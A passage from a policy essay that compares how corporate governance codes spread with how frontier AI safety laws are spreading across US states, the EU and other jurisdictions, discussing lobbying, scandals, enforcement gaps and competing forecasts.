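In Gerner-Beuerle's model, the first code to adopt a rule roughly tripled the rate at which others adopted it, while the seventh made almost no difference. If frontier AI laws spread in the same way, California and New York should influence other legislatures more than the tenth state to pass one will.

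There is no sign yet that adoption is speeding up. Two of the 50 states passed a frontier law in 2025 and one of the remaining 48 did in 2026, so the yearly rate fell from 4 percent to about 2 percent. Three laws are too few to establish a trend, and 2026 was an unusual year because the White House was lobbying against such bills. Most state legislatures also finish their work by early summer, so they had only a few months to respond to the laws signed in September and December 2025. The 2027 sessions will therefore be a fairer test.

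The EU's example has had even less effect on binding law. Two years after the AI Act passed, none of the other 19 jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied had clearly copied its requirement that developers evaluate their models. Judging by how corporate governance codes spread, the first adopter should have been the most influential.

An early adopter can also shape the content of later rules, as California's SB 53 did in New York and Massachusetts. But governance codes tightened after the Cadbury Code, and Illinois's audits may be an early sign that frontier laws will also tighten. The prediction covers how fast laws spread, not whether SB 53 will remain the standard.

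### Clauses that bind powerful interests

Countries with controlling shareholders were slow to recommend independent directors, although such countries arguably needed them most. The least popular of the six rules that Gerner-Beuerle tracked also restrained a powerful person, by requiring a retiring chief executive to wait before becoming chairman. Twelve years after the first code recommended a waiting period, only a quarter of code issuers recommended even one year, and many codes did not mention the subject.

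Frontier AI rules have a similar gap. CSIS compared nine texts and found that many do not require a developer to put a named senior person in charge of the safety framework. CSIS suggests that legislators are reluctant to impose personal accountability and that companies have resisted it.

Geography also provides some support. California, where several frontier developers are based, dropped its audit clause, while Illinois, where none is headquartered, kept one. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) reports that France and Germany, citing competitiveness, successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's rules on the models that underlie other systems. France is home to the AI developer Mistral. The demanding bills in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, which have no frontier developers to object, also fit the pattern. But none has become law, so they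 show only that drafters there were willing to ask for more.

New York is a counterexample because its governor cut the RAISE Act back almost to California's text, even though no frontier developer has its headquarters in the state. This may be because AI companies lobby wherever they sell. A German controlling family had little reason to care about the British code, but a developer in San Francisco cares about New York and EU laws because they apply to its models. Where a company is based should therefore matter less for AI rules than ownership did for governance codes.

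### Scandals and crises

Maxwell's pension fraud did not cause the Cadbury Code, but it gave a document in progress a much larger audience.

Enron's collapse had a similar effect in the United States. The company filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, and the House of Representatives passed a fairly mild bill the following April. In late June the telecoms company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud, and on 30 July the president signed the much stricter Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act required chief executives to personally certify their companies' accounts and listed companies to have audit committees made up entirely of independent directors. Both episodes suggest that a scandal can determine when a rule passes and how strict it is, if a draft already exists.

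| Event | Harm to outsiders | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Coloroll and Polly Peck collapse, 1990 | Investors lost money | A voluntary code in December 1992 |
| Enron and WorldCom, 2001–02 | Investors and employees lost savings | A federal law eight months after Enron's bankruptcy |
| Grok's sexualised images, early 2026 | People appeared in fake images without consent | Regulators responded within days, and an EU ban applies from December 2026 |
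| Anthropic restricts Mythos, April 2026 | None known at the time | A voluntary testing scheme after two months, and no federal law after eight |

The American government changed course after Mythos, but only to a limited extent. The model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. Kevin Hassett, who heads the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing such models only after "they've been proven safe", according to CSIS. The executive order that followed in June did not go that far. Under the order, developers are asked to let government agencies test their models for 30 days before release but may refuse, according to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026).

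The response to Mythos may have been mild because Anthropic held the model back before it hurt anyone, so nobody had a loss to complain about. Enron's bankruptcy, by contrast, left thousands of people with worthless shares, and members of Congress had to face them in an election year. The case of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, supports this explanation. Its images had identifiable victims, and Just Security reports that major jurisdictions responded within days. The EU then used the Digital Omnibus to ban AI systems designed to make intimate images without consent, probably at least partly because of Grok.

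The two American responses also had opposite effects abroad. Sarbanes-Oxley applied to foreign companies with shares listed in the United States, so an American scandal led to new rules for companies in other countries. After Mythos, the federal government issued an export directive on 12 June that barred anyone who was not a US citizen from using Mythos or Fable, another Anthropic model. The directive gave other governments no safety rule to copy.

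Surprises that hurt nobody can also prompt legislation. Crum attributes the AI Act's provisions on general-purpose models to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. But if every surprising release counts as a trigger, the prediction that incidents trigger laws becomes almost impossible to refute, because in 2026 nearly any new law would follow such a release within a few months. For a fair test, researchers would have to list the qualifying incidents, based on the harm they caused, before looking at the dates of the laws. California's SB 53 would then count against the prediction, because it followed a veto, an expert report and a year of ordinary bargaining rather than an AI disaster.

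### Similar texts, unequal enforcement

The study of transplanted legal systems found that countries gave shareholders similar protection on paper even though their courts worked very differently. Governance codes have the same problem, since some countries require companies to say whether they comply and others make this disclosure voluntary.

AI rules already differ more in force than in vocabulary. Only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues collected are binding, and the strictest-sounding ones are often the hardest to enforce. Nearly 70 percent of the absolute bans give no method for detecting a breach. Singapore's framework for generative AI recommends reporting incidents above a certain level of seriousness but does not define that level.

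Small differences in scope can matter as much as fines. Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations. The EU presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, so the developer must evaluate it and reduce its risks unless the developer can show that the model is an exception. South Korea's safety duties begin at 10²⁶ operations, so the developer has none there, although the two laws use much of the same language.

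Regulators' resources are also uneven, and small compared with the companies'. Wilkinson and colleagues put the EU's allocation for implementing and enforcing the AI Act at €1 billion. They say the £100 million Britain gave its AI institute over its first two years is less than a major AI company spends in a week.

California, New York and Illinois will provide the best test because their laws share most of their definitions. If California's attorney general rarely acts while officials in New York or Illinois often do, the wording can't explain the difference. Some variation in enforcement is normal under any set of laws, so only a large and lasting gap would support the prediction. If none of the three states ever uses its powers, the prediction will remain untested, though the laws will have failed in another way.

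### Where the comparison fails

The most important difference between corporate governance and AI safety is who gets hurt. Bad governance mainly harms a company's own investors, who can vote against the directors or sell their shares. Selling lowers the share price, which managers care about. The victim of an AI-enabled attack on a hospital may never have heard of the model's developer and has no shares to sell. The developer's customers could put pressure on it, but they buy the model for what it does for them and bear little of the risk to strangers. Disclosure alone will therefore probably achieve less for AI than it did for boards, and the rising compliance of British companies is an optimistic guide to how AI developers will respond.

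Governance codes cover thousands of companies, so researchers could calculate that 56 percent of a British sample followed every provision. Frontier AI laws cover only a handful, and an average of five or six companies mostly reflects which companies are included. Each AI developer also has more influence over the rules. Lobbying by a few of them shaped SB 53, whereas no single listed company could have rewritten the Cadbury Code.

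The small number of developers could also help a regulator, which could get to know every developer and keep inspectors in each one, as central banks do with the largest banks. Bank supervision may be a better precedent for enforcement than governance codes.

Investors can learn something by counting the independent directors in an annual report, even if some are independent in name only. The number of tests a developer ran is much less informative about safety, because a weak test can miss a dangerous ability that a skilled attacker would find. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026, which CSIS cites, warns that sophisticated attackers can often get around current safeguards. Counting the jurisdictions that require evaluations would therefore exaggerate progress more than counting the countries with rules on independent directors did.

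Governance codes could also spread slowly without much harm, because a chairman's job changed little between 1992 and 2003. In Gerner-Beuerle's sample, other countries usually began to copy a strict rule one to three years after the first adopter, and it spread among them over the next four to seven years on average. AI developers, however, replace their best models within months. The 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws dates from October 2023, and CSIS points out that more efficient methods may give smaller models the abilities that legislators worry about. By the time a law has spread to 20 states, its threshold could have stopped identifying the dangerous models.

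Finally, no government saw another country's corporate boards as a threat. Countries competed for investment through their governance codes, but adopting a strict code did not give a rival an advantage. Many officials in Washington and Beijing see AI as a source of military and economic power, so they may see a rule that slows developers at home as a concession to the other country. Wilkinson and colleagues add that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to its companies' confidential models, and that the United States sees no reason to bind its industry by treaty when it can regulate at home.

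This rivalry may cause AI rules to spread within two separate groups of countries. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of minerals, chips and AI infrastructure. In July 2026 China brought 29 countries together in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) says neither is a settled bloc yet. But the US government has reportedly warned countries that signed its AI Opportunity Statement that they cannot belong to both.

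If the blocs become more divided, governments may copy safety rules mainly from their own bloc, and adopting a rule could become a sign of loyalty. Governance codes had no equivalent. For now this is speculation, since Pax Silica concerns supply chains more than safety and at least one Chinese developer signed the Seoul commitments.

### Rival forecasts

Other writers expect AI rules to develop in ways that the history of governance codes does not capture. Their forecasts mostly concern different things, so more than one could be right.

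Crum doubts that the EU's AI Act or any other law will become the world's standard. He relies on Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's theory of experimentalist governance, which describes independent jurisdictions that face the same problem without knowing what works. They watch one another's results and borrow selectively, converging on methods that prove effective and staying different where their circumstances differ. He thinks the AI Act itself is partly an experiment. Under the Act, national authorities supervise high-risk systems, a central office supervises general-purpose models, and either approach may come to dominate.

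Illinois's mixture of Californian and New York clauses looks like the selective borrowing Crum has in mind, but the state's legislators had no results from either law to learn from. Crum also expects the EU to learn from others as much as they learn from it, which the Brussels effect does not predict. The best evidence for his view would be a European amendment that adopted a clause because it had worked in an American state or South Korea.

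Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, is much more pessimistic about countries without a frontier developer. He accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is an effective way to carry out the Act. But he thinks a developer that finds a rule too burdensome will ask the American government for help, and that Europe will back down. He also argues that regulating foreign companies by setting conditions on market access works best when few politicians are paying attention, as with the EU's data protection law. In his view, each further attempt meets opposition sooner, and AI now gets attention everywhere. He would rather these countries prepare for misuse and for the economic damage AI might do to them.

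Leicht expects each success at regulating foreign technology companies to make the next harder. This contradicts the record of governance codes, where, in Gerner-Beuerle's model, each early adoption makes the next more likely. The difference may come from how the companies react. Governance codes applied to a country's own listed companies, so no foreign government had a reason to retaliate.

Recent events partly support Leicht. The EU postponed its high-risk rules while American officials were pressing it on trade, but the duties on general-purpose models took effect on time. A better test will come when the EU's AI Office first orders an American developer to do something expensive. If the company obeys and the EU keeps the order in place despite American pressure, Leicht will have been too pessimistic. His argument does not apply to California, which regulates developers on its own territory.

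Wilkinson and colleagues, who write for the London think tank Chatham House, expect rapid progress on binding international rules only after a crisis. They cite the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident, which led to conventions that Cold War tension had blocked, and the 2007–08 financial crisis, which led to the Financial Stability Board and new bank capital rules. In their account, a crisis briefly shortens the time for decisions and weakens those who would normally veto them. Governments make good use of this period if institutions, experts and monitoring already exist. They therefore recommend drafting treaties in advance and agreeing on the conditions that would give AI institutes emergency powers.

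The Cadbury Code, already in progress when Maxwell's fraud came to light, fits this forecast well. But the forecast is based on well-known crises, most of which produced new rules. The authors acknowledge that not all crises do, and cite the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning. Their forecast also concerns international agreement, which is harder to achieve than the spread of domestic laws. Domestic laws can spread without a crisis, as California and New York have shown. A binding agreement between the United States and China to limit frontier models without a prior disaster would refute the forecast.

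Cyrus Hodes, in *Who Governs AI When the World Is Divided*, worries that rivalry between the United States and China is undermining the institutions that AI summits have set up. Schwab and colleagues summarise the outcome he considers most realistic as "convergence through practice", in which voluntary commitments lead to shared ways of assessing models, then to common standards, and finally to market expectations that work much like regulation. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that many international forums are already converging on the same problems without demanding uniform rules.

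The route from the Seoul commitments to SB 53 is a good example of practice turning into law. But after the Grok scandal, xAI blocked the images only in places where they were illegal. That is one company and one kind of harm, but it shows that practice can continue to differ with local law even when the public reaction is similar everywhere.

Hodes's forecast is the easiest of the four to check soon, because Illinois's audit duty starts in January 2028. If most frontier developers hire independent auditors before then, or publish the same audits for customers in places that do not require them, they will have gone beyond what the law required. If they wait for the deadline and limit the audits to what Illinois requires, binding rules will have caused the change.
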